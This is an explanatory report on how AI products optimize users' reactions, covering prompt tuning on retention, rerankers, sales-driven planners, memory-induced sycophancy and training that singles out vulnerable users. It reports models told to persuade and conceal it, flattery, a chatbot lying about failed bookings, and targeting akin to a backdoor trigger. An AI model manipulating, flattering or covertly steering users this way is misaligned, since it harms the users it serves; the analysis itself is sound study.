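People write most system prompts by hand, but in *automatic prompt optimization* software writes them, usually in a loop. Suppose the headache app starts with "You are a helpful health assistant". A second language model reads that prompt along with some conversations and their scores, and proposes a few rewrites, one of which adds "close by offering to go through the rarer causes". The software tries each version on live users, stored messages or simulated users. It then averages each version's scores, keeps the best prompt and repeats the process with it.

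Write $s$ for the text of the prompt and $r$ for the score. The loop looks for

$$\max_{s} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s,\, x)}\left[r(x, y)\right],$$

which has the same form as the training objective, except that the search runs over wordings instead of weights. With doctors' grades as $r$, it looks for prompts that produce accurate answers. If $r$ records whether the user wrote back, the same loop optimizes users' reactions, and nothing else in the software has to change. The choice of score can decide whether a tuned prompt keeps or erodes a model's safe behaviour, as Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) found in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*

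Methods differ mainly in how they propose changes to the prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) lists several kinds, including searches over individual words or word fragments, evolutionary methods and "textual gradients", which are written criticisms of a prompt's failures. Another method, GEPA, has a model reflect on what went wrong before it rewrites the prompt. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* also recommends reporting how many individual cases each revision fixes and how many it breaks, because an average can hide both. For example, if a new prompt raises the number of users who write back from 40 in 100 to 42, it may have gained two users and lost none, or gained twelve and lost ten.

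*SAGE* (2026) describes a loop of this kind that uses conversations with real users to tune the system prompt of Ash, a mental-health support chatbot from Slingshot AI. In each cycle, Ash runs on the current best prompt, and SAGE analyses the thousands of conversations that result. An A/B test then compares one to three new candidate prompts that clinicians have reviewed. Candidates that do worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy drop out. The winner is the remaining candidate with the largest gain over the current prompt, measured mainly by day-one retention, which is roughly the share of users who come back the next day.

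The safety and sycophancy tests protect users only against the problems they measure. A prompt that made people slightly more reliant on Ash could still be selected if it scored no worse on those tests. Next-day return is also an ambiguous target for this product, since people may come back because the conversation helped or because they feel no better.

The selection pressure in such a loop may be fairly weak, because retention is noisy. If three candidates were exactly as good as the current prompt, one of them would still show higher retention three times in four, unless the rule required a statistically significant lead. Detecting a rise in retention from 30% to 31% takes about 33,000 users per group by the usual standards. An operator with less traffic has a good reason to test prompts on simulated users instead.

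### Tuning the prompt and the reranker together

The best prompt for a single draft may not be the best one when a reranker chooses among several. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two prompts. The first gets the right answer 40% of the time on one question and 90% on another, while the second gets it 62% of the time on both. The first prompt is more accurate on average with a single answer per question (65% to 62%), but the second is more accurate with a majority vote over ten answers (77% to 63%).

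Best-of-n tends to favour prompts whose drafts vary. Suppose that under one prompt, every draft in the headache app has a 40% chance of getting an answer. Under another, half the drafts have a 50% chance and half have 20%. The steady prompt wins with one draft, by 40% to 35%, but the varied one wins with four, by 48% to 40%. In the bell-curve model, a prompt whose drafts have average score $\mu_s$ and standard deviation $\sigma_s$ is worth

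$$\mu_s + a_n \sigma_s,$$

where $a_n$ is the gain from selection (1.03 for four drafts). Tuning the two layers together can therefore supply the variety that the proprietary models' drafts may have lacked in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiment.

Mahmud and colleagues' algorithm treats each combination of a prompt and a number of drafts as one option. In each round it generates replies under the remaining options, scores them and drops the worse half, so sixteen options take four rounds. It saves money by reusing drafts, since a set of sixteen drafts also serves as four sets of four. In one test with Llama 3.3 70B, the best prompt and the best number of drafts both depended on the weights given to helpfulness, harmlessness and cost.

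Their scores measured qualities such as helpfulness and correctness, not user reactions. But the method needs only the model's outputs, so a company that rents a model could use the method with predicted user reactions as the score. Users would see the highest-scoring of several drafts, so someone who checked the resulting prompt by reading one draft per message would see its typical replies instead.

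### One instruction in an online bookshop

The best evidence on how far a prompt alone can move people comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. The software randomly marked one in five displayed books as sponsored, so sponsored books were no better or worse than the others.

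Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others chatted with one of five leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. In one version of the chat, sponsored books came first in a row of recommendations, but the model described every book neutrally. In another, the researchers instructed the model to persuade people to pick the sponsored books. Two other versions kept that instruction, but one added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and the other also told the model to hide the persuasion.

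| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 (not significant) |
| Chat, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 |
| Chat, told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 |
| The same, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 |
| Told to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 |

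Random choice would have given 20%. Moving from search to chat made no significant difference, but instructing the model to persuade raised the share of people who picked a sponsored book by 34 points over the neutral chat. If the instruction didn't drive anyone away from sponsored books, it changed the choice of nearly half the people who would otherwise have picked an unsponsored one. The five models didn't differ significantly in any version of the chat, so the effect isn't specific to one developer's training.

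The labels had surprisingly little effect. The 5.7-point difference was not significant, although the margins of error are consistent with a reduction of about 12 points. The researchers also ran the labelled version about two weeks after the unlabelled one, with new participants, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the one between neutral and persuasive chat.

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Scores were low mainly because few people noticed any. Only 22.3% of people in the persuasive chat reported bias, and 14.6% did when the model concealed its aim. Those who noticed could usually identify the promoted books, with 80% accuracy in the persuasive chat and 68% when the model concealed its aim.

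Concealing the persuasion may not benefit the operator. In the openly persuasive chat, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book and only 22.3% noticed any bias, so at least 38.9% chose one without noticing bias. In the concealed version, that share was at most 40.7%. An operator who tuned a prompt purely for sales would have little reason to make it subtle, unless the few who noticed complained or left.

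The researchers then offered each participant a dollar instead of the book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between versions. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the models had produced real conviction. That seems too strong, because the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40 and more than six in ten participants still took the dollar, so most can't have cared much about their choice in any version. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 points in the persuasive chats, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along.

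The models rarely lied. They promoted sponsored books with superlatives and links to the reader's tastes, and wrote 67 more words about each of them than about the alternatives. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise. The researchers didn't assign the tactics at random, so the models might have used them more with people who were easily swayed. Playing down the alternatives is hard to catch, because each lukewarm description can be defensible and the bias shows only when it is compared with the description of the sponsored book.

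Salvi and colleagues wrote these prompts by hand and did not tune them on sales, so the experiment doesn't measure what an optimization loop would add. It does show that a loop could change results substantially by rewriting the prompt, since two prompts for the same model produced results 34 points apart. The stakes were low, though, and each person shopped only once. People may resist more when choosing a pension, or after a few bad recommendations.

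### Prompts that keep people talking

Companion apps have an obvious use for a prompt that increases engagement, but operators rarely publish their prompts, so outsiders mostly see the replies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) audited 1,200 user farewells on the six most-downloaded companion apps and found recurring patterns of emotionally manipulative replies that could keep the user from leaving.

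Such a reply could come from a system prompt, from fine-tuning on romantic fiction or from a reranker. When someone says goodbye, a reranker like Chai's may well score a draft that makes them feel guilty higher than a friendly "see you tomorrow". To find out whether the prompt is the cause, a test has to change only the prompt and keep the model and the user's messages the same, as the bookshop experiment did.

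An auditor could use existing benchmarks to test what an operator's system prompt adds. *INTIMA* (2025) contains 368 messages, modelled on Reddit posts about AI companions, and checks whether a model encourages or resists a user's attempts to treat it as a companion. The auditor could run these messages with and without the prompt and attribute the difference to the prompt. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for manipulation over several turns, which suits tactics that build up gradually. But GPT-4o both plays the user and judges the result, so the scores depend on how much GPT-4o behaves like a person.

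### How a planning agent chooses its next message

Suppose the headache app also sells a £40 video consultation, and the operator adds a planner whose target is a sale. Before each message, the planner goes through these steps:

1. It estimates what the user believes and wants. It might put a 70% chance on "thinks it's stress" and 30% on "fears something serious". This estimate is the planner's *belief state*.
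2. It lists possible moves, such as offering the consultation now, asking about family history or explaining tension headaches.
3. It simulates the user's likely replies to each move, usually with another language model playing the user, and continues the most promising conversations for a few more turns.
4. It scores how each simulated conversation ends, here with 1 for a sale and 0 otherwise.
5. It averages those scores for each opening move and sends the message with the best average. When the real user answers, it updates its belief state and starts again.

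Write $Q(b, a)$ for the value of move $a$ when the belief state is $b$. Before the conversation's last turn, the value of a move comes from what it leads to,

$$Q(b, a) = \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\max_{a'} Q(b', a')\right],$$

where $u$ is the user's simulated reply and $b'$ the belief state after it.

The number of possible conversations grows quickly. Three moves with four replies each give 12 branches after one exchange and 1,728 after three. Planners therefore often use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which spends most of its simulations on branches that look good while still trying neglected ones. *Broaden your SCOPE! Efficient Multi-turn Conversation Planning for LLMs with Semantic Space* (2025) gives the usual rule, which is to follow the move with the largest

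$$Q(b, a) + \lambda\sqrt{\frac{\log N(b)}{N(b, a)}},$$

where $N$ counts earlier visits and $\lambda$ sets how much the search explores. A move that the search has rarely tried gets a bonus that shrinks with each visit. Even so, the paper argues that calling a second language model for every simulated turn is impractical. In *Planning Like Human* (2024), the planner also asks a language model several times to judge the user's state, converts each answer to a preset score, and finally picks the move that the search visited most.

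The same methods can serve the user. The planner in *Uncertainty as a Planning Signal* (2026) keeps a belief state about what the user is looking for and plans ahead to find it. It simulates the user's replies by looking up the attributes of the remaining candidates, which takes very little compute and no language model.

*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) instead gives a reward of 1 when a simulated user ends the conversation with a sign of engagement, and 0 otherwise. It uses the search to build pairs of better and worse replies. Training on these pairs puts the steering in the model's weights, so it works without a planner.

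### Steering that no single reply reveals

Suppose offering the consultation straight away leads to a sale 10% of the time. The planner could first ask whether anyone in the family has had a stroke or a brain tumour. If half of users remember someone, and 40% of them then accept the offer, compared with 10% of the others, asking first sells to 25% of users. A planner would therefore ask the question, while a reranker that scored each reply by its chance of an immediate sale would make the offer at once.

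A careful doctor might ask that question too. A reviewer who graded the app's messages one at a time would see a sensible question and then a relevant offer, with nothing false in either. The steering is in why the app asked and how it used the answer. To detect it, the reviewer would need the planner's records, or enough conversations to tell whether the app asks when the answer would help the diagnosis or when it would help the sale.

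Planning and reranking partly overlap, because a reward model like the one in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment can favour a reply that sets up a later argument, even though the model doesn't simulate the conversation. An explicit planner leaves more evidence, because an auditor with access can read the simulated conversations it rejected. It also computes the route to its target, which makes its influence intended in the sense that Carroll, Chan and colleagues describe.

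### Does planning make models more persuasive?

The most recent comparison is in *A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026), a benchmark also known as ATF-Persu. It has 1,000 invented people, each with a history that explains their opinion. Two of them might both find camping exhausting, one because the tent leaked and the other because she did all the shopping, driving and cooking. Promising a better tent would address only the first person's reason.

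DeepSeek has up to seven rounds to persuade each listener, who is played by a language model. It either argues directly, plans from the listener's inferred beliefs and desires, or uses a "strategic" method that keeps estimating the listener's stance and adjusts its arguments. Persuasion succeeds only if the listener explicitly accepts, with no conditions left open.

| Simulated listener | Direct | Planning from beliefs and desires | Strategic |
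|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 19.5% | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5 nano | 25.2% | 34.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 10.0% |

The strategic method roughly doubled the success rate with every listener. But the success rate depended heavily on which model played the listener, with five times as many successes against GPT-5 nano as against Qwen. On three older benchmarks with DeepSeek as the listener, the strategic method succeeded 89% to 100% of the time. Direct prompting already succeeded 78% to 99% of the time, which leaves little room to measure what planning adds.

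These figures don't isolate the value of looking ahead. The strategic method tracks the listener's stance and uses extra computation, and either could explain part of the gain. The benchmark's goals also come from fact-checks and official sources, so the persuader is usually arguing for something true. The evidence would not always support a planner selling consultations.

Results with real people suggest that a model may not need this kind of planning. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader had to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals by revealing some facts and withholding others. Which facts would work depended on what the target already knew and valued. The persuader could sometimes see this information and sometimes had to ask for it.

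The researchers first used a bot that changed its choice only when the facts revealed to it justified the change. OpenAI's o3 persuaded the bot 65% of the time when o3 could see the bot's information and preferences, but only 6% of the time, no better than chance, when o3 had to find them out. People persuaded the bot 22% and 29% of the time in the same two conditions. o3 asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts.

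o3's weakness largely disappeared with human targets. When people played the bot's role and o3 had to discover their views, it succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. When people acted on their own values, the figures were 43% and 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant. o3 did well despite asking less than one question per game on average in both experiments, partly because people volunteer what they want and accept a proposal that suits both sides.

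The samples are small. The researchers excluded more than half of the games in the experiment on people's own values, often because the target's first choice didn't match their survey answers. That left as few as 18 games per condition. o3 is also an old model by late 2026, and newer ones may be better at asking questions.

These results could mean that planners add little, because a fluent model with plenty of facts already persuades people without modelling them. They could also mean that a planner supplies what o3 lacked, because a belief state shows the model the user's knowledge and values. When o3 could see real targets' values, it persuaded 94% of them, compared with 43% when it couldn't. But that comparison used the smallest group, and the difference was no longer significant when Moore, Cooper and colleagues relaxed their exclusions. o3 also had survey answers, which are better than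 anything a planner could infer from a few messages.

### Simulated users and real ones

A planner's choices are only as good as its simulated user. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, recorded people's agreement with a claim after every message from GPT-5 and compared the results with simulations. Their own simulated listener is a small network of beliefs. It splits each message into claims, raises or lowers the probability of the beliefs each claim bears on, and has a language model write a reply that fits the updated beliefs.

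A GPT-5.4 judge scored how human the conversations and belief changes looked, out of 100. The belief network got 81.3, real people 80.0 and an ordinary language model playing a listener 64.7. But when the researchers compared simulated belief changes directly with real ones, the network and the ordinary model were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 0.143 and 0.145 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network may therefore be better at producing conversations and belief changes that look human than at predicting what a particular person will believe.

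A cruder test separated the ordinary model from the belief network more clearly. The researchers used a "persuader" that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The ordinary model's agreement shifted more in response to this repetition than to GPT-5's arguments. In one conversation about government censorship of the internet, its agreement rose from 3% to 92% after repetition alone, while GPT-5's arguments barely changed it. Among six persuaders, the repetitive one ranked second with the ordinary model as the listener and last with the belief network.

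A planner that practised on the ordinary model would learn to repeat itself. This is over-optimization again, this time against the simulated user instead of the reward model. Errors also accumulate over a simulated conversation. If each simulated reply is realistic 80% of the time, all three replies in a three-turn plan are realistic only about half the time. Replanning after every real message limits this accumulation, because the planner then starts from what the user actually wrote.

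Simulated users also differ from real people in tasks other than persuasion. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing users on the same set of tasks. The simulated users gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models were not reliably more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies in which simulated users were predictable and cooperative in ways that people are not. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) points to evidence that simulations also hide differences between demographic groups.

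The percentages from ATF-Persu are therefore probably a poor guide to how many real people a planner would persuade. The ordering of the methods is better evidence, since it held for all three listeners. But all three were language models and may share the same faults, and the ranking of six persuaders changed when the belief network was used as the listener. The strategic method's advantage over ordinary prompting has been shown only in simulations, and no one has yet compared it with the direct method on randomly assigned people.

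Real people also differ in how much they move, which an average doesn't show. In Moore, Goodman and colleagues' data, 44 people barely moved, while 40 moved by 44 points on average, mostly early on, and then drifted partly back. Their method would have split any set of people into two groups, so the division may be artificial. But if some users do respond strongly to the first message or two, a planner could identify them early and concentrate on them.

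Poor simulators may also be a temporary obstacle. A company with a popular assistant can train a simulated user on real conversations and check the simulation's predictions against what its users do next.

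## What do memory and user profiles add?

Memory lets a planner draw on a person's earlier conversations instead of relying only on the current one. Suppose the person with the headache once told the app that painkillers do more harm than good. The app can now pass that belief to the model that writes the drafts, the reranker that chooses between them, or both.

### From conversation to profile

A typical memory system works in three steps, which *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) calls extraction, retrieval and formatting. In extraction, a language model reads a conversation and writes short notes about the user, such as "thinks painkillers do more harm than good". The software stores these notes and, when the user returns, retrieves those that seem relevant to the new message. It then formats them, for example as a bulleted list, and adds them to the prompt the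 model reads.

According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), consumer assistants usually put the whole set of notes into the system prompt at the start of each conversation instead of searching it. ChatGPT may write new notes after any message, while Claude may write them at the end of a session. Part of this account rests on system prompts that outsiders extracted from the products, so the details may be wrong or out of date.

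### Informing the drafts or informing the choice

Write $m$ for the stored profile. If the software only adds it to the prompt, the drafts come from $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, m)$ instead of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, and nothing in the system predicts how the user will react. The software can also give the profile to the reward model. The reranker then shows

$$\arg\max_i \; \hat{P}(\text{user writes back} \mid x, y_i, m).$$

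Suppose the headache app has one calm draft and one alarming draft, and a fifth of its users are anxious about their health. Their chances of writing back are:

| Users | Calm draft | Alarming draft |
|---|---|---|
| Most users (80%) | 40% | 30% |
| Anxious users (20%) | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone, on average | 38% | 36% |

A reranker that uses only averages shows everyone the calm draft, and 38% write back. One that can identify anxious users shows them the alarming draft instead, and the overall reply rate rises to 44%. The whole gain comes from the anxious users, who now write back twice as often.

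A user profile helps a reranker only if it changes the order of the drafts for at least some users. If the profile shows only that a user replies to everything, it raises every draft's score without changing the order. The profile also has to contain something the conversation doesn't already reveal. Anxious people often write anxious messages, so a reward model that takes those messages as input can target anxious users without any memory.

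### How profiles affect the drafts

Adding a profile to the prompt can make a model more agreeable even if nothing scores its replies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 American students took their everyday questions to a chatbot running GPT-4.1 Mini, sending 90 messages each on average. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

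Each model answered without context, with a student's full chat history, and with a profile that a model had condensed from that history. The changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic without context | Change with chat history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
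| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the reply, and Jain and colleagues think such instructions may matter more than the context itself. Some of the effect didn't depend on information about the user. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations from a public dataset raised sycophancy by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

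The researchers also asked two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, to describe each student's personality, and the students rated the descriptions. Students whom a model had described well didn't get significantly more agreeable advice, so the rise in agreeableness looks general rather than tailored to each student.

Chat history alone didn't bring the model's political explanations significantly closer to the students' views, but the explanations did move closer when the model had guessed those views correctly. When the guess was very accurate, students rated the explanations a quarter to half a point higher for political match, on a four-point scale, than when the model made no guess.

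*PersistBench* tested 18 models on 200 cases in which a stored belief could distort an answer that ought to be objective. The median model failed in about 97% of them, and the best model, GPT-5.2, failed in 59%. These figures are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find combinations of notes and questions that made models fail. They also counted a case as a failure if any of three replies was sycophantic. GPT-5.2's failure rate per reply must therefore be between 26% and 59%.

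The any-of-three count is the relevant one for a reranker. A reranker that drew three drafts from GPT-5.2 and always preferred a sycophantic draft could show one in 59% of these cases.

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) measured "over-personalization", which includes bringing personal details into unrelated answers, repeating them, and sycophancy. It tested six models with and without memory, and every memory system lowered the scores, by 26% to 61%. GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting factual mistakes in questions fell from 81 out of 100 without memory to between 38 and 44 with it.

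The memory systems often retrieved notes even when none were relevant. The models then weighted each word-piece of the notes more than twice as heavily, on average, as each word-piece of the question, though these attention weights are only a rough guide to what determined the reply. Simple retrieval did less damage than systems that summarize a user's life and character.

### What extraction leaves out

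A user profile can make a model more sycophantic than the full conversation would, because the profile leaves things out. Suppose the headache app had answered the user's remark about painkillers by explaining that occasional use is safe for most people. If the profile records only the user's belief, that explanation is lost, and the model bases its next reply on the mistaken belief.

The benchmark in *Recalling Too Well*, called MIST, tests for this. Bensal and colleagues generated conversations in which a user expresses a misconception, and then asked a model a question on which that misconception points to a wrong answer. They measured how often the model switched to the user's answer on questions it had got right without any context. The model saw either the whole earlier conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems had made from it. These are the results for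 GPT-5.2:

| What the model saw | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

On the moral questions, Mem0 supplied only 1.3 notes on average, or 47 tokens (word-pieces). All five model families tested became more sycophantic with memory. Claude Sonnet 4.6's sycophancy rate rose from 1.6% with the conversation to 40.2% with Mem0's notes.

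Bensal and colleagues changed the notes and the prompt around them one at a time to measure the effect of each. With notes and the usual memory prompt, the rate on moral questions was 31.2%. Replacing the notes with the full conversation under the same prompt lowered it to 21.4%, and also cutting the prompt to a minimum lowered it to 12.6%. Both the notes and the usual prompt therefore raise the rate, the notes by more.

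The notes mostly record what the user said. When the assistant in the earlier conversation criticized the misconception instead of supporting it, the sycophancy rate with Mem0 barely changed, from 43.7% to 42.1%. Zep seems to keep more of what the assistant said, and its rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user accepted the criticism, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%.

Notes can also help. When the stored belief was correct, Mem0's notes corrected 87% of the model's wrong answers to moral questions, though there were few wrong answers to correct. In effect, the notes let the user's past opinion influence the answer, whether or not that opinion is correct.

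MIST is a hard test because each stored misconception bears directly on the question that follows. In a real profile, most notes will have nothing to do with most questions. The misconceptions also came from a language model, not from users. Still, the benchmark shows that memory can do harm without anyone optimizing for a reaction, which is incidental influence under the earlier distinction.

### Repairing memory

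Bensal and colleagues tried three repairs on Mem0. For each one, they separately tested how well the system recalled facts, because a memory system that retained nothing would also be free of sycophancy.

| Version | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on recall test |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0 unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| Warning that notes may be misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| Extraction also covers the assistant's messages | 20.3% | 75.2% |
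| Summary of both sides replaces the notes | 12.8% | 75.7% |

The summaries did best, which suggests that shortening a conversation isn't itself the problem. But their rate is still twice the 6% for the full conversation, and this version couldn't update old summaries with new facts. To include the assistant's messages, the researchers relabelled them as the user's. The resulting notes often recorded the misconception and its correction as a single confused opinion held by the user, so a product would need a version that distinguishes the speakers.

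Filtering out irrelevant notes has limited benefit. In *PersistBench*, including only notes that closely resembled the question cut sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures on questions that needed memory from 20% to 97%, which is close to switching memory off. When a separate language model chose the notes, sycophancy hardly changed. This makes sense, because a mistaken belief about painkillers is relevant to a question about painkillers, so a relevance filter would keep it.

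Of the prompts that Pulipaka and colleagues tried, one written by the prompt optimizer GEPA achieved the best balance. That prompt told the model to sort notes by relevance and never to treat a user's beliefs as fact. Hu and colleagues found that reranking, filtering and compressing memories only partly solved the problem and often reduced useful personalization.

### Does personal information make a model more persuasive?

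The evidence so far concerns profiles used to generate drafts. The persuasion experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues also gave a profile to a reranker's reward model, which makes it the most direct test of using profiles to score drafts.

In the first study, the researchers put the opening rating and explanation of their view for some participants in the model's prompt. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which included this information and nine further details, such as age, education and party. In the second and third studies, the reranker's reward model received the same kind of profile in a random half of conversations.

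Across all three methods, personalization moved opinions by an additional 0.43 points on the 100-point scale, with a margin of error of about 0.2, and no single method added more than 1 point. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points, so personalization accounted for about a twentieth of the effect. By comparison, the reranker added 2.32 points for the Llama models.

Another experiment by Salvi, who led the bookshop study, seems to point the other way. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 had personal data about them, their odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward were 81% higher than when they debated a person. An increase of that size turns a 50% chance into 64%.

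However, the 81% is relative to human opponents who had no personal data, not to GPT-4 without the data. GPT-4 without the data also had an advantage over people, but it was smaller and not statistically significant, so only part of the 81% can come from the data.

The two experiments also measured different outcomes, but this explains little of the gap. By a standard conversion, 81% higher odds correspond to about a third of a standard deviation. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, that is about 8 points. This is close to AI's entire lead over random online workers in the later experiment with expert persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues isolated the effect of personal information and had a far larger sample, so their estimate is the better guide to political persuasion in a single conversation.

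These two experiments may be a poor guide to a product that people use every day. Their profiles contained only a few facts and at most a short explanation, much of which people probably reveal anyway in a seven-turn conversation. A year of someone's chats could show which arguments have worked on that person before, and neither experiment tested anything like that. Information about a user may also have more effect on which book they choose, or whether they keep chatting, than on their views on immigration.

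### Targeting a vulnerable minority

An average gain of 0.43 points could also come from a large effect on a few people. If the profiles affected only one participant in fifty, that person would have moved about 21 points further.

Williams and colleagues studied such a minority using simulated users. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with ordinary safety training, on the users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and repeated the cycle of chatting, rating and training several times. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing. A "gameable" group rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them to give in, while everyone else rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short background description, and those of the gameable users made them sound gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

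Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while advising the other 98% appropriately. This still happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as something set the two groups apart. Training did not change the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Williams and colleagues compare the user's profile to a backdoor trigger, a hidden cue that switches on bad behaviour.

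The countermeasures helped only in some cases. Increasing the share of safety examples to as much as three quarters of the training data did little. In another setting, where a chatbot had to report failed bookings, a second model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about the bookings but learned to discourage people from making them.

The researchers designed the gameable users, so the experiment doesn't measure how many real people reward harmful encouragement. It shows that training can find such people and single them out if they exist.

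Much of this would apply to a reranker whose reward model takes a user profile as input. Training had to find one set of weights for everybody, but a reranker selects responses separately for each person, so the preferences of the 98% don't protect the other 2%. The reward model needs enough examples to learn from, but 2% of Chai's 50 million partial conversations would be a million. (Chai's reward model used only the end of each conversation, so it had little information for targeting users.) Targeting would also be harder to detect, because tests of the base policy give the same results whatever the reranker does. A tester would have to send the same question under different profiles to find it, as a later section explains.

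Removing harmful drafts before reranking would probably have the same weakness as removing harmful conversations from training. The reranker would pick the highest-scoring draft that remained, which might contain a subtler form of the same harm.

The extreme behaviour, however, depends on training. Llama at first responded well in almost all of these conversations, and its replies became more extreme as each round of training built on the last. A reranker can't build on its earlier choices unless its logs are used for training. With only four drafts to choose from, it would rarely find one that encourages drug use. For a vulnerable user, it would more often find something milder, such as a draft that agrees too warmly or leaves out a warning.

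Training also distorted the model's written reasoning, which began to justify harmful replies as good for the user. A reranker doesn't change the model's reasoning, and the operator can switch it off to stop it from affecting later replies.

A product that gives the profile to both the drafting model and the reranker avoids some of these limits, because the drafts become more agreeable. On MIST's moral questions, a reranker that always preferred agreement among four drafts could raise GPT-5.2's sycophancy to at most 21% with the full conversation, but to as much as 88% with Mem0's notes. With a profile, the reranker could reserve agreeable drafts for the users most likely to reward them.

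## When does a system optimize for the user, and when does it optimize the user?

A reranker that shows agreeable drafts only to the people most likely to reward them chooses words for their effect on a person. Plenty of software optimizes just as hard without doing that. When someone asks an agent for the cheapest Friday flight to Lisbon, the agent searches through fares. The traveller's wishes define the search, and changing them would not help the agent find that flight.

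Write $g$ for what the user wanted when they asked, $w(a)$ for the state of the world after the system takes action $a$, and $u(a)$ for the user's state afterwards, meaning what they then believe, want and feel. The flight agent looks for

$$\max_a \; r_g(w(a)),$$

while a system that picks words to change the user's choice looks for

$$\max_a \; r(u(a)).$$

The flight agent optimizes *for* the user. The system that picks persuasive words optimizes *the user*, whose state is now the thing it controls.

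A system that optimizes for the user and one that optimizes the user can share the same planner design. *Plug-and-Play Policy Planner for Large Language Model Powered Dialogue Agents* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses one design for bargaining, emotional support and teaching Italian. A small model picks the next move from a fixed list, and a large model with frozen weights puts the move into words. To change the job, an operator swaps in a small model trained with a different reward.

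In the bargaining version, the planner works for a buyer. If $p$ is the agreed price, $s$ the seller's target and $b$ the buyer's, the buyer's share of the gap between the targets is

$$\frac{p - s}{b - s}.$$

The seller's share of an agreed deal is one minus the buyer's share. An operator could reward the seller's share instead, which would turn the same design into a shop's sales agent that bargains against the customer. Reinforcement learning raised the buyer's average share from 23% to 34% (counting failed bargains as zero), though the proportion of bargains that ended in a deal fell from 66% to 61%. The sellers were simulated with GPT-3.5, so these results are weak evidence about bargaining with people today.

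In a real bargain, the seller is a person too. An agent can serve its user faithfully by influencing someone else, and that person may have reason to object even if the user does not.

### Three ways to answer one question

Suppose a language course costs £96 a year. A subscriber who opened it five times that year asks the company's assistant, "Should I renew this subscription?" The assistant drafts three replies. All the numbers below are invented.

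| Draft | Accuracy | Predicted approval | Predicted renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "You've opened it five times this year, about £19 a visit. Unless you expect that to change, I'd let it lapse." | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| B: "You clearly care about learning, and you know yourself best. Either choice would be a good one." | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| C: "You've learned 300 words, and people who stop often forget them. Renewing protects that progress." | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

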